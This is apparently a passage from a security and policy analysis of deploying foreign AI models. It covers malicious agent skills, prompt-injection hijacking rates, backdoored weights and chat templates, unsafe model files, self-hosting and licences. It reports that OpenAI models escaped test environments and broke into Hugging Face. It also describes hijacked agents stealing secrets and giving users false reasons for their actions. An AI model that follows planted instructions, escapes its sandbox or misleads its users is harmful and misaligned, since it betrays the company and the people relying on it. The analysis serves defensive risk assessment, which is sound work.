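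*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) searched more broadly and found a much lower rate. Of 98,380 skills collected from public registries, 157 were malicious, or about 0.16%. This counts only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers could confirm, so the true rate may be higher. Of the 157, 73% had hidden features. The most common technique was to download and run a script from elsewhere, and many of the skills also stole passwords. Others used plain-language instructions to change the agent's decisions or suppress its security warnings, which is a form of agent hijacking.

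*SKILLLITE* also mentions a deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw", which tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. A company was exposed to this attack only if it installed the skill, regardless of whether it used or banned DeepSeek's weights.

### The same weights in a different harness

The harness also affects what a model can do. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced an index of how well 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, could attack a realistic company network without human help. Each model controlled a computer but had no menu of tools or other supporting software. Its score is the average of two marks:

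C = (V + K) / 2

V measures how well a model finds software flaws, and K measures how far it gets into a network. In September, Anthropic's Claude Mythos ranked first with a score of 80 (V = 74, K = 86), and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th with a score of 13 (V = 0, K = 27). Booz Allen then connected Sonnet to an attack harness that supplied tools and memory and helped it recover from mistakes. The company reported that Sonnet with the harness "rivaled" Mythos.

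Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness, although The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the harness as closing a gap of 67 points. Booz Allen mostly discusses taking over the network, so the harness may have raised K and left V unchanged. If V stayed at 0, even the maximum K of 100 would give an overall score of only 50. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, which gives the company a reason to stress the danger.

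Work by Niels Provos, described by Aspen Digital, gives the general finding some support. He used a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to replicate some of Mythos's discoveries of software flaws. Booz Allen did not test Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses, so its results don't show how much those models would improve. In an update of 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, but still tested them without harnesses. A buyer therefore can't use the ranking to judge how much damage a finished agent could do on the company's network.

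A harness can also make a model safer. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from isolated test environments and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The tests lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it during similar tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

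OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so the improvement could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. The word "can" suggests that the effect was smaller in some cases. OpenAI also changed the harness and the system prompt together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested six models directly and through three harnesses, acknowledges a similar problem. Each harness included its own prompts, so the results show the combined effect of the prompts and the rest of the harness.

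*SafeEvolve* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on a test of harmful tasks where lower scores are better. The model initially scored 56.45. Improving only the harness, mainly by adding written guidance for the model to consult, lowered the score to 16.80, while training the weights without the improved harness raised it to 63.82.

Other harnesses have the opposite effect. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) placed OpenAI models in five harnesses built for scientific research and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Under an automated attack that kept revising its requests, GPT-5.5 complied 2% of the time without a harness and between 38% and 60% of the time in one. For another model, the effect of a harness ranged from a 20-point fall in compliance to a 20-point rise.

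### Which measures work on the harness?

Readable source code makes hidden behaviour much easier to find. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Developers were reading it within hours, and they found that the program appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. OpenAI publishes the code for Codex, so customers can inspect it and build the program from the version they inspected. But few customers could read half a million lines, let alone check them again after every update.

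Staying on one version gives reviewers time to examine each update before employees receive it, but it also delays security fixes. For example, a company that had stayed on Claude Code 2.1.196 would have kept the hidden signal. The behaviour of a program like Trae can also change without a version update, because its developer can turn features on or off remotely.

Turning off reporting should reduce the data a harness sends to its developer, but the setting may cover only part of the program, as in Trae. The customer needs to watch the network traffic to see whether the reports have stopped, and may need to block the remaining connections.

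A customer can send prompts to a host it trusts by choosing the endpoint, the address that receives the model requests, but it can't assume that this setting redirects everything else the program sends. Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol* explains that Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly to check whether its "fast mode" is available. That check may be harmless, but it happens even if the user has chosen another address.

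A company can keep its own list of approved skills and tool servers and stop employees from installing others. Reviewers need to read each skill's written instructions as well as its code, and pin the versions of any packages it installs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes attackers who look for package names that a skill refers to but nobody has registered, then publish malicious packages under those names. A skill that was safe when the company approved it could install one of these packages the next time it runs.

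Changing the model does little to reduce these risks. A more careful model might refuse a malicious instruction in a skill or ask the user before running a suspicious command. But it can't stop the harness from copying files in the background, because the harness can do that without calling the model.

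## Which attacks need more than one layer?

A malicious host or harness can steal data by itself. Weights do harm only when someone or something acts on the model's output, such as when a person runs insecure code it wrote or a harness carries out its tool calls.

If neither the harness nor the host is malicious, a thief who wants to steal data through the agent needs five things at once. A harmful instruction has to be present, either as a backdoor in the weights or in something the agent reads, such as an email. The model has to follow it, and the harness has to offer a tool that can carry it out. That tool has to be able to access a secret, such as a password or a customer's file. Finally, there has to be a way to send the data to the thief.

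Call these five events I (instruction), F (following), T (tool), S (secret) and W (way out). The probability of a theft during a single task is:

P(theft) = P(I) · P(F | I) · P(T | I, F) · P(S | I, F, T) · P(W | I, F, T, S)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(F | I) is the probability that the model follows a harmful instruction once one is present. Because the probabilities multiply, the theft fails if any of them is zero. Sabotage has fewer requirements, since an attacker who only wants to delete files doesn't need a secret or a way to send data out.

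### A worked example

The example is a company whose agent reads customers' emails and looks up their orders. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, not measured. Each one assumes that the conditions above it are met.

| Condition | Who mainly controls it | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| I: a harmful instruction is present | The developer, or whoever writes what the agent reads | 0.001 |
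| F: the model follows it | The developer | 0.20 |
| T: a suitable tool is available | The harness and its settings | 0.90 |
| S: a secret is within reach | The company | 0.50 |
| W: the data can get out | The company | 0.80 |

Multiplying the five numbers gives 0.000072, or about 7 thefts per 100,000 tasks. If the agent handles 10,000 emails a year and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000072)^10,000, or about 51%.

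The company could switch to a model that follows harmful instructions half as often, which would lower the yearly chance to about 30%. Or it could keep the model and remove the agent's access to secrets, by giving it no passwords and letting it open only the order the customer is asking about. If the company removed every secret, P(S) would be zero and the theft would be impossible, whatever instructions the model followed. A real company would probably miss some, but if a secret were within reach in 5% of tasks instead of 50%, the yearly chance would fall to about 7%.

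This comparison overstates the better model's advantage, because a real attacker can try again. If a model follows one attempt in five, at least one of 25 independent attempts will work 99.6% of the time. Halving that rate only lowers this to 92.8%. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that trying each of five attacks 25 times on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have raised it to almost 100%, so the model must have resisted some of the attacks fairly consistently.

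Attackers can also tailor their instructions to the model. In the same work, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new one that CAISI developed with the UK AI Security Institute succeeded 81% of the time. A company that chose the model because of the first figure would have badly underestimated P(F | I). If the agent has no access to a secret, an attacker can't steal it through the agent, even with repeated or tailored attacks.

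A backdoor supplies both the harmful instruction and the model's readiness to follow it. Once the trigger is present, P(F | I) can be close to 1 even if the model is very good at ignoring hostile emails. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), from the software security company JFrog, describes weights trained to leak a secret when a harness gives them a command tool. Removing the secret works against both backdoors and hostile emails, so a company doesn't need to know which it faces.

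### How often do models follow hidden instructions?

In a typical hijacking test, the researchers plant the instruction, supply the tools, make the secret accessible and leave open a route for sending it out. The success rate therefore roughly estimates P(F | I), with the other four probabilities set to 1. It measures how a model behaves in a particular test harness, not the chance that a company using the model will lose data.

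In September 2025, NIST tested three DeepSeek models against American frontier models. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on the American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login details.

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers ran the weights locally instead of using the vendor's service, so DeepSeek's servers can't have caused the weakness. Ticong also reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. The ratio for this one task, about nine, is close to NIST's average.

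If the rest of the chain stayed the same, a twelvefold difference in compliance would cause roughly twelve times as many thefts. This is a good reason not to give R1-0528 access to a company's email. It is weaker evidence about Chinese models in general, because all three Chinese models in the evaluation came from one developer. NIST's summary also doesn't say whether the "frontier" models in this comparison included gpt-oss, the only American model evaluated that has open weights.

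CAISI got a more favourable result when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, again running the weights on its own servers. It hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American ones.

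CAISI described GLM-5.2 as "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. CAISI was right to be cautious, because the automated test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instruction. The American models also ran with their developers' safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its own training. Some of the remaining gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may therefore come from those safeguards rather than from the models' weights.

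Newer Chinese models did even better in a simple test by Reflection, an American developer. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection ran its own model, Beam, and ten others in the same harness. It planted a message that posed as the user and asked the agent to do something harmful first, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. It then repeated the test with a short policy in the prompt telling the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the models. Each cell has two figures, one for each of two sets of tasks.

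| Model | Developer's country | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 17.9% / 10.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% |
| Beam | United States | 3.1% / 3.6% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | 32.5% / 38.6% | 5.2% / 11.6% |

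Reflection had no obvious reason to make its Chinese competitors look good, which makes their low rates more believable. A policy of a few sentences from the harness also cut GPT-OSS-120B's rate to about a sixth on one set of tasks and less than a third on the other. Without any attack, the policy reduced the share of tasks GPT-OSS-120B completed by only 1.1 percentage points on the first set and 3.3 on the second, where the difference was just two tasks.

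But every model in this test faced the same fixed message. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) found that attacks which adapt to the model can still defeat even the most robust models, and that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resist them very poorly. These three models have the lowest rates in the table, but a buyer can conclude from those rates only that the models resist a familiar attack.

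### The Gray Swan competition

People are also good at finding new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants tried to hijack 13 models in scenarios that involved office tools, coding and operating a computer through its screen. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

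Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at 4.8%.

Even the lowest rate isn't very reassuring, because participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced. But attacking was easier in the competition than it usually is, because participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off the filters that normally protect some of these models.

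The researchers later tried a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, while none of the selected attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company therefore can't rely on an unusual model for safety, since an attack developed for a stronger model may work on it too.

### What does origin predict?

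The later results don't divide by country as neatly as those from 2025, when a buyer could reasonably have guessed that a model was easy to hijack just from knowing that it came from DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model, had the worst rate in the competition. DeepSeek V4 Flash and its successor V4.1 Flash behaved very differently in Reflection's test, so a model's version can evidently matter more than its country of origin.

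Small open-weight models seem to be vulnerable whichever country they come from. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on hidden instructions in compliance documents. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against a Qwen model from China, 85.5% against a Llama model from the United States and 83.8% against a Mistral model from France. The rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, a closed American model.

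The best closed American models seem to resist determined attackers better than Chinese open-weight models. But American open-weight models haven't shown the same advantage, so the gap may have more to do with the developers' training and additional safeguards than with their country. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

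The developer's nationality still affects the risk of a planted backdoor, but anyone can write a hostile email. Nationality doesn't affect whether the agent can read secrets or send them outside the company, and the company can limit both abilities without replacing the model.

### Removing the secrets

Coding agents often run in an environment that contains passwords and access keys for databases and cloud services. A company can instead keep the keys in a separate program that adds them to approved requests after the requests leave the agent's environment. The agent can then use a service without seeing its key. This makes S zero for the key, but a hijacked agent could still misuse the service while connected to it.

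Keeping the real key from the agent takes extra work to set up, and the agent may then be unable to investigate a fault that occurs only with that key. Some secrets can't be withheld. An assistant that summarises confidential emails has to read them, so the company has to stop the attack at another step.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It mainly removes the tool, T, and can also block access to some secrets. In one of CAISI's test attacks, the instructions were for the agent to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. An agent that can read files but can't delete them or send email couldn't do any of this.

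That agent also can't tidy a folder or answer a customer. Someone has to decide which permissions each job needs and change them when the job changes. A general assistant that handles email, files and payments is attractive because it has broad access, so least privilege takes away much of its appeal.

Some designs go further and prevent outside content from choosing the agent's actions. One of them, CaMeL, sets the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 40 cases. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5%, but the agent completed only 32.5% of users' tasks under attack, down from 70%. With a lighter defence, PromptArmor, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75% of tasks. For most companies, CaMeL's additional protection would not justify losing more than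 half of the agent's useful work. CaMeL might also fail against a backdoor, because a model still writes the plan.

### An approved list for outbound traffic

A company can remove W by blocking every connection from the agent's environment except those to approved destinations. The operating system or the network has to enforce the list of approved destinations, since a malicious harness could bypass its own settings. The list also has to cover every kind of outbound traffic, because one that applied only to web pages would leave other routes open.

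Haryati and Zychlinski point out that an agent with no network access is nearly useless, because it can't install packages, read documentation or contact other services. A list of approved destinations preserves some of these abilities, but a coding agent regularly needs a site that isn't on the list yet, so either the programmer waits or the list grows. Data can also leave through an approved destination if strangers can receive it there, as they can through an email service or a code-sharing site.

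Unless the company runs the model itself, the list also has to include the model's host. The list can stop a hijacked agent from sending a customer's file to a thief, but it can't keep the file from a foreign host if the file is part of the prompt.

Combining imperfect measures can greatly reduce the risk. In the worked example, if the company reduces P(S) from 0.50 to 0.05 and P(W) from 0.80 to 0.08, the yearly chance of a theft falls from 51% to 0.7%, with the same model and the same number of hostile emails. Neither measure would stop a hijacked agent from deleting the company's files, which is one reason to limit its permissions too.

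### Human approval

A harness can require a person's approval before a tool call runs. If the person refuses, the model can't use the tool, so T is zero for that action. This protects against both theft and sabotage, whether the instruction came from an email or from the weights, but only if the person notices that something is wrong.

If a person has to approve every tool call, a task with 300 calls takes 50 minutes of approvals at ten seconds each, and the person will probably stop reading long before the end. It makes more sense to ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo or sends data somewhere new. The agent can then read files and run tests without interruption, but the person won't catch an attack that uses only actions the company considered harmless.

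Checking an agent's actions afterwards is a poor substitute for approving them beforehand. Dziemian and colleagues note that users tend to look only at an agent's final answer, and the full record of its actions is usually too long and complex to inspect. In some of their scenarios, the hijacked agent also had to give the user a convincing but false reason for what it had done. An approval request should therefore show the command itself, or the recipient's address and the attached files, instead of the model's explanation of them.

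## What does self-hosting remove, and what does it leave?

Companies that use Chinese models often say they self-host them, but they use the term for three different arrangements. Some run the model on machines they own. Others rent machines from a cloud company and run the model themselves. Still others send their prompts to a domestic company that runs the model as a managed service.

A single seller may offer both of the last two. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue has a "managed compute" option, which puts the weights on virtual machines reserved for one customer and charges by the hour. Its "serverless" option gives the customer an address for a model that Microsoft hosts, and usually charges per token. The serverless option keeps prompts away from a foreign developer, but it isn't self-hosting in the sense used here, because the customer doesn't control the computers.

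The table assumes that the weights are foreign and everything else is domestic.

| | Own machines | Rented machines | Domestic managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of data | No outside company receives prompts for inference. The harness or a hijacked agent can still leak them. | The developer gets no prompts. The cloud company could copy the machine's memory. | The developer gets no prompts. The host can read all of them. |
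| Trained-in behaviour | Remains, but nobody outside can swap the weights. | Remains. The cloud company could tamper with the machine. | Remains. The host can also swap the weights or add to the prompt. |
| Misuse of tools | Remains | Remains | Remains, and the host could insert a tool call. |
| Loss of access | Nobody can switch the model off remotely. | The cloud company can end the rental, but the customer can move the weights. | The host can withdraw the model. Another host may offer it. |
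| New duties | Hardware, model files, templates, inference software, patches and logs | The same, except hardware | Few, apart from checking the host |

### What changes on an organisation's own machines?

Self-hosting removes the outside host, so a foreign government can't compel it and it can't silently replace the model with a cheaper one. An organisation can record a hash of every model file when it approves the model, then check the hashes each time the model loads.

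Hugging Face benefited from self-hosting a model in July 2026, after OpenAI models that had escaped from their tests broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, stayed on the company's systems.

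Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, uses this case to argue against a US ban on foreign open-weight models. He gives American companies three reasons to use Chinese models: they are cheaper, run on a company's own hardware, and have proved capable at security work. The incident supports the last two, but an equally capable American open-weight model would have done the same job. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to set up a large model during an emergency, and it advises other companies to choose and test one beforehand.

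The lack of a host's filters helped Hugging Face, but it can also be a weakness. Microsoft turns on filters for harmful content by default when it hosts a language model, while customers who use managed compute have to add their own. GLM-5.2 was also reading text produced by an attacker, which might contain hidden instructions to hijack an agent, and self-hosting doesn't make a model better at ignoring them.

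Self-hosting also leaves trained-in behaviour in place. CrowdStrike and NIST ran DeepSeek's weights themselves, so their results apply directly to a company that does the same. A company that holds the weights can retrain them, though retraining has limits.

Self-hosting the model doesn't limit what the harness can do. A code editor like Trae could still send reports to ByteDance, and a malicious skill could still steal passwords. Self-hosting does make it easier to restrict outbound traffic, because the agent no longer needs to connect to an outside model host.

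### Model files that run code

A host normally checks the model files, keeps its software up to date and protects its servers. Natanzi and Tang list what can go wrong at these stages, including tampered weights, unsafe model code, exposed servers and badly configured logs. An organisation that self-hosts has to deal with all of this itself.

Some model files can run an attacker's code on the computer that opens them. Pickle, a format built into Python, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and one of those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs a command. An attacker can therefore put a command in a pickle file that runs as soon as someone loads the model. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of any machine that loaded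 it.

Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is the weights themselves, stored as numbers, so a program can load the file without running any code from it. Safetensors doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the numbers that encode the backdoor are as valid as any others.

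Many developers still use risky files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, and found that open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects.

A flag doesn't prove that a file contains malware, and a popular model may well be harmless. More worryingly, none of the common coding patterns the researchers extracted showed any sign of developers checking where a model came from. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work showing that carefully written pickle attacks can get past current scanners. Recent versions of PyTorch, the main software library for training models, block most dangerous pickle instructions by default, but developers can turn this protection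 off.

A model in the safetensors format may still come with separate Python code for loading it, as Kimi K3 does. vLLM is a popular program for running open-weight models. Its instructions for this model, *Kimi-K3* (2026), include the setting "trust-remote-code", which allows code from the model's download page to run. They also start vLLM in a "privileged" container, which has almost complete access to the server. If someone put malicious code in the download, these two settings together could give it control of the machine. There is no evidence that Moonshot's code is malicious, but a cautious company would read it, keep a fixed copy and load the model on a machine without internet access.

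Attackers have used fake models to deliver malicious code. In 2026, HiddenLayer investigated a counterfeit of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face that stole browser sessions and passwords from people who loaded it. The company linked the attack to six other uploads with similar loading code, one of which imitated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The six appeared on 24 April, the release date Thomas gives for the real V4 Pro. Someone looking for the new model could have downloaded malware from a criminal with no connection to DeepSeek.

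The intruder at Hugging Face also got in through files that could run code, one of the main risks of handling other people's AI files. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited a custom loading script and a flaw in how the company processed templates in dataset settings. Hugging Face used self-hosting to investigate the attack.

### Templates and inference software

An organisation that self-hosts also has to check the chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* altered the templates of 18 models. When a trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, with no measurable change on ordinary prompts. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so checking only the hashes of the weight files would miss it.

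An attacker can also use a template to attack the server. In 2024, the developers of llama-cpp-python, a program for running models on ordinary computers, fixed a flaw that let a template run any command. An organisation should therefore read the template before approving a model and keep its hash with the others.

The inference software can have serious flaws even when the model files are safe. In April 2025, vLLM's developers fixed one that received the maximum severity score of 10. Servers that used an add-on called Mooncake to share work between machines accepted pickle data over the network without checking who had sent it, so anyone who could reach the right port could run code on them. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported similar flaws in several other inference programs, including SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Developers had copied the unsafe code from one project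 to another.

A company that self-hosts has to watch for such announcements and install the fixes itself. The newest models make this harder because they often need software that has had little testing. The vLLM instructions for Kimi K3, for example, called for a pre-release version of vLLM.

An inference server also needs a password and a restricted network. The example in the K3 instructions uses the word "EMPTY" in place of an access key, which is convenient for a test but dangerous on a server that strangers can reach. In 2025, Cisco researchers found more than 1,100 servers running Ollama, another inference program, open to the internet. A company that saves its prompts also has to protect the logs. DeepSeek left a million log entries in an open database.

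### How much memory does a trillion-parameter model need?

The memory for a model's weights is:

M = N × b / 8

N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits per weight, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For a model with one trillion weights at 4 bits each, M is 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes.

Kimi K2.6 is about this size. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputing centre Discoverer, puts the 4-bit version at 594 GB on disk. The extra 94 GB comes partly from scale factors, which the software uses to turn 4-bit values back into more precise numbers. K2.6 has one scale factor for every 32 weights, which adds about 62 GB if each takes 16 bits. Some parts of the model also use more than 4 bits per weight.

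The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recommends about 640 GB in total, but vLLM's general catalogue lists 714 GB. K2.6 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, but different tokens need different weights, so all the weights have to be available.

The table shows how much memory each model's weights alone need, calculated with the formula, and lists hardware that can run the model. The figures for the two smaller models come from Thomas.

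| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | One such card plus the computer's main memory |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two such servers (2,256 GB) |

A small firm can therefore run a useful model on a good workstation. It can even run K2.6 without a full server if it accepts lower speeds. Thomas reports 29.1 tokens per second on four high-end consumer cards, with much of the model in the computer's main memory. That is enough for one person or a small team.

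Kimi K3 is difficult to run even for an organisation with two servers. One user reported on the page for Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a memory fault stopped the model from working with vLLM on 16 H200 chips, but that it worked with SGLang. Once the weights were loaded, the machines had room for about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the million that K3 can handle. With only one request running, the model produced 16.8 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about a minute.

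Self-hosting is also expensive unless many people use the model. Thomas assumes a low price of $2 an hour per chip, or $11,680 a month for eight. He concludes that buying access is cheaper by orders of magnitude, but he uses DeepSeek's price for V4 Flash, a model small enough to need only part of such a server. GLM-5.2 is a fairer comparison, because its 753 billion weights take up about 377 GB at 4 bits. At Z.ai's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, $11,680 buys about 2.7 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 per second, day and night. A busy online service might need that many, but a single department would not. Uren's claim that Chinese models are cheaper therefore holds for hosts' prices, but usually not for self-hosting.

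### When a domestic company runs the model

Most organisations that want the largest models will pay someone else to run them. Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* says that Microsoft won't share prompts or answers with the model's developer, but may give the model's publisher a customer's contact details and how much the customer uses the model. A foreign publisher could learn from this which companies depend on its model. That might help someone choose a target, but it reveals far less than the prompts would.

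The service may also involve another company. Through Foundry, Microsoft offers models run by Fireworks AI, an American company, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. Microsoft warns that it shares data with Fireworks for this service and that its commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe doesn't apply. Microsoft can also retire models sold by the token with only 15 days' notice. A customer that chose Microsoft for its data protections could lose some of them by choosing a different model from the same catalogue.

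A large cloud company may not have tested the models it offers, even if customers assume it has. In March 2025, Microsoft said that it scanned its most prominent models for malware, tampering and backdoors, and that experts had examined DeepSeek R1 especially closely. In its current documentation, Microsoft says that it has evaluated the models Azure sells directly, but that all others "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". It also says that it doesn't evaluate the safety or security of the Fireworks models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in the online journal Just Security, presents this as a retreat from Microsoft's original claim to have tested DeepSeek R1, and adds that Amazon and Google have never publicly made similar claims about any Chinese model.

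But Microsoft separates evaluated from unevaluated models by how it sells them, not by where they were trained. The models it has not evaluated include Anthropic's, and a Chinese model that Azure sold directly would count as evaluated. Someone else may also have checked the files. Hugging Face says it and Microsoft screen the models in the Hugging Face collection on Foundry for security before listing them.

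These checks are also better suited to finding malware than trained-in behaviour. In 2025, Microsoft described its search for backdoors, giving code execution and network calls as examples. The models that Hu and colleagues trained to produce a dangerous command contain neither, because the command appears only as text when the trigger is present. Microsoft acknowledged that no scan can catch everything. A well-known host is a good reason to trust that the developer won't receive the prompts, but it is little evidence of what the developer trained the model to do.

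### The Kimi K3 licence

A developer can't delete weights from other people's computers, but its licence can limit how those people may legally use them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for K3 goes further. If a company or its affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

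The limit covers the companies' total revenue, not just what they earn from K3. The blog Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The words "any commercial purpose" also seem to require a large cloud company to have an agreement even to use K3 for its own programming.

A hospital or bank that runs K3 for its own staff would normally need no agreement with Moonshot, because it isn't selling access to the model. But if it buys K3 from a large domestic host, its access may depend on a contract between that host and Moonshot. The Just Security article warns that customers might never see the terms. Moonshot could refuse to renew the contract or ask for more money, but neither would give it access to anyone's prompts.

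The licence has not stopped other companies from offering K3. When Moonshot released the weights, the gateway OpenRouter already listed seven hosts, most charging the same price as Moonshot. Some hosts pass restrictions on to their customers. Databricks, an American data company, for example, forbids customers to use Moonshot's models or their output to build a competing AI system.

Other licences can prevent self-hosting. Thomas notes that MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model, and that the licence for its H3 video model excludes Britain, the United States, the European Union and South Korea. Developers can also stop publishing weights. Alibaba offered its flagship Qwen3.7-Max only as a hosted service from April 2026, though companies could keep using the earlier Qwen models they had downloaded.

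## How far can testing and retraining deal with trained-in behaviour?

An organisation that has downloaded a model's weights can question the model as often as it likes, examine its inner workings and train it further. Questioning works well for finding behaviour that appears often on prompts the tester thinks to try.

Suppose a company wants to check whether a model writes vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentions Tibet. CrowdStrike's rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 19% without the mention and 27.2% with it. To detect a difference of that size, the company needs n answers to each version of the prompt:

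n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). For rates of 0.19 and 0.272, n is about 410. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per version, which gives only about a 59% chance of detecting that difference.

If the rise were half as large, the company would need about 1,550 answers per version instead of 410. Testing many phrases also takes more answers per version, because some phrases will seem to matter by chance. For the original rise, testing 120 phrases with a standard correction for the number of comparisons would take about 1,000 answers per version, or some 121,000 in total. All these figures assume independent answers, so repeating the same few tasks would not be enough.

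### What does a clean test rule out?

If a model fails with probability p on each prompt, the chance that it passes N prompts in a row is (1 − p)^N. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / N

Under the statistical rule of three, a company that sees no failures in 3,000 answers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. An agent that handles 10,000 emails a year could still fail about ten times.

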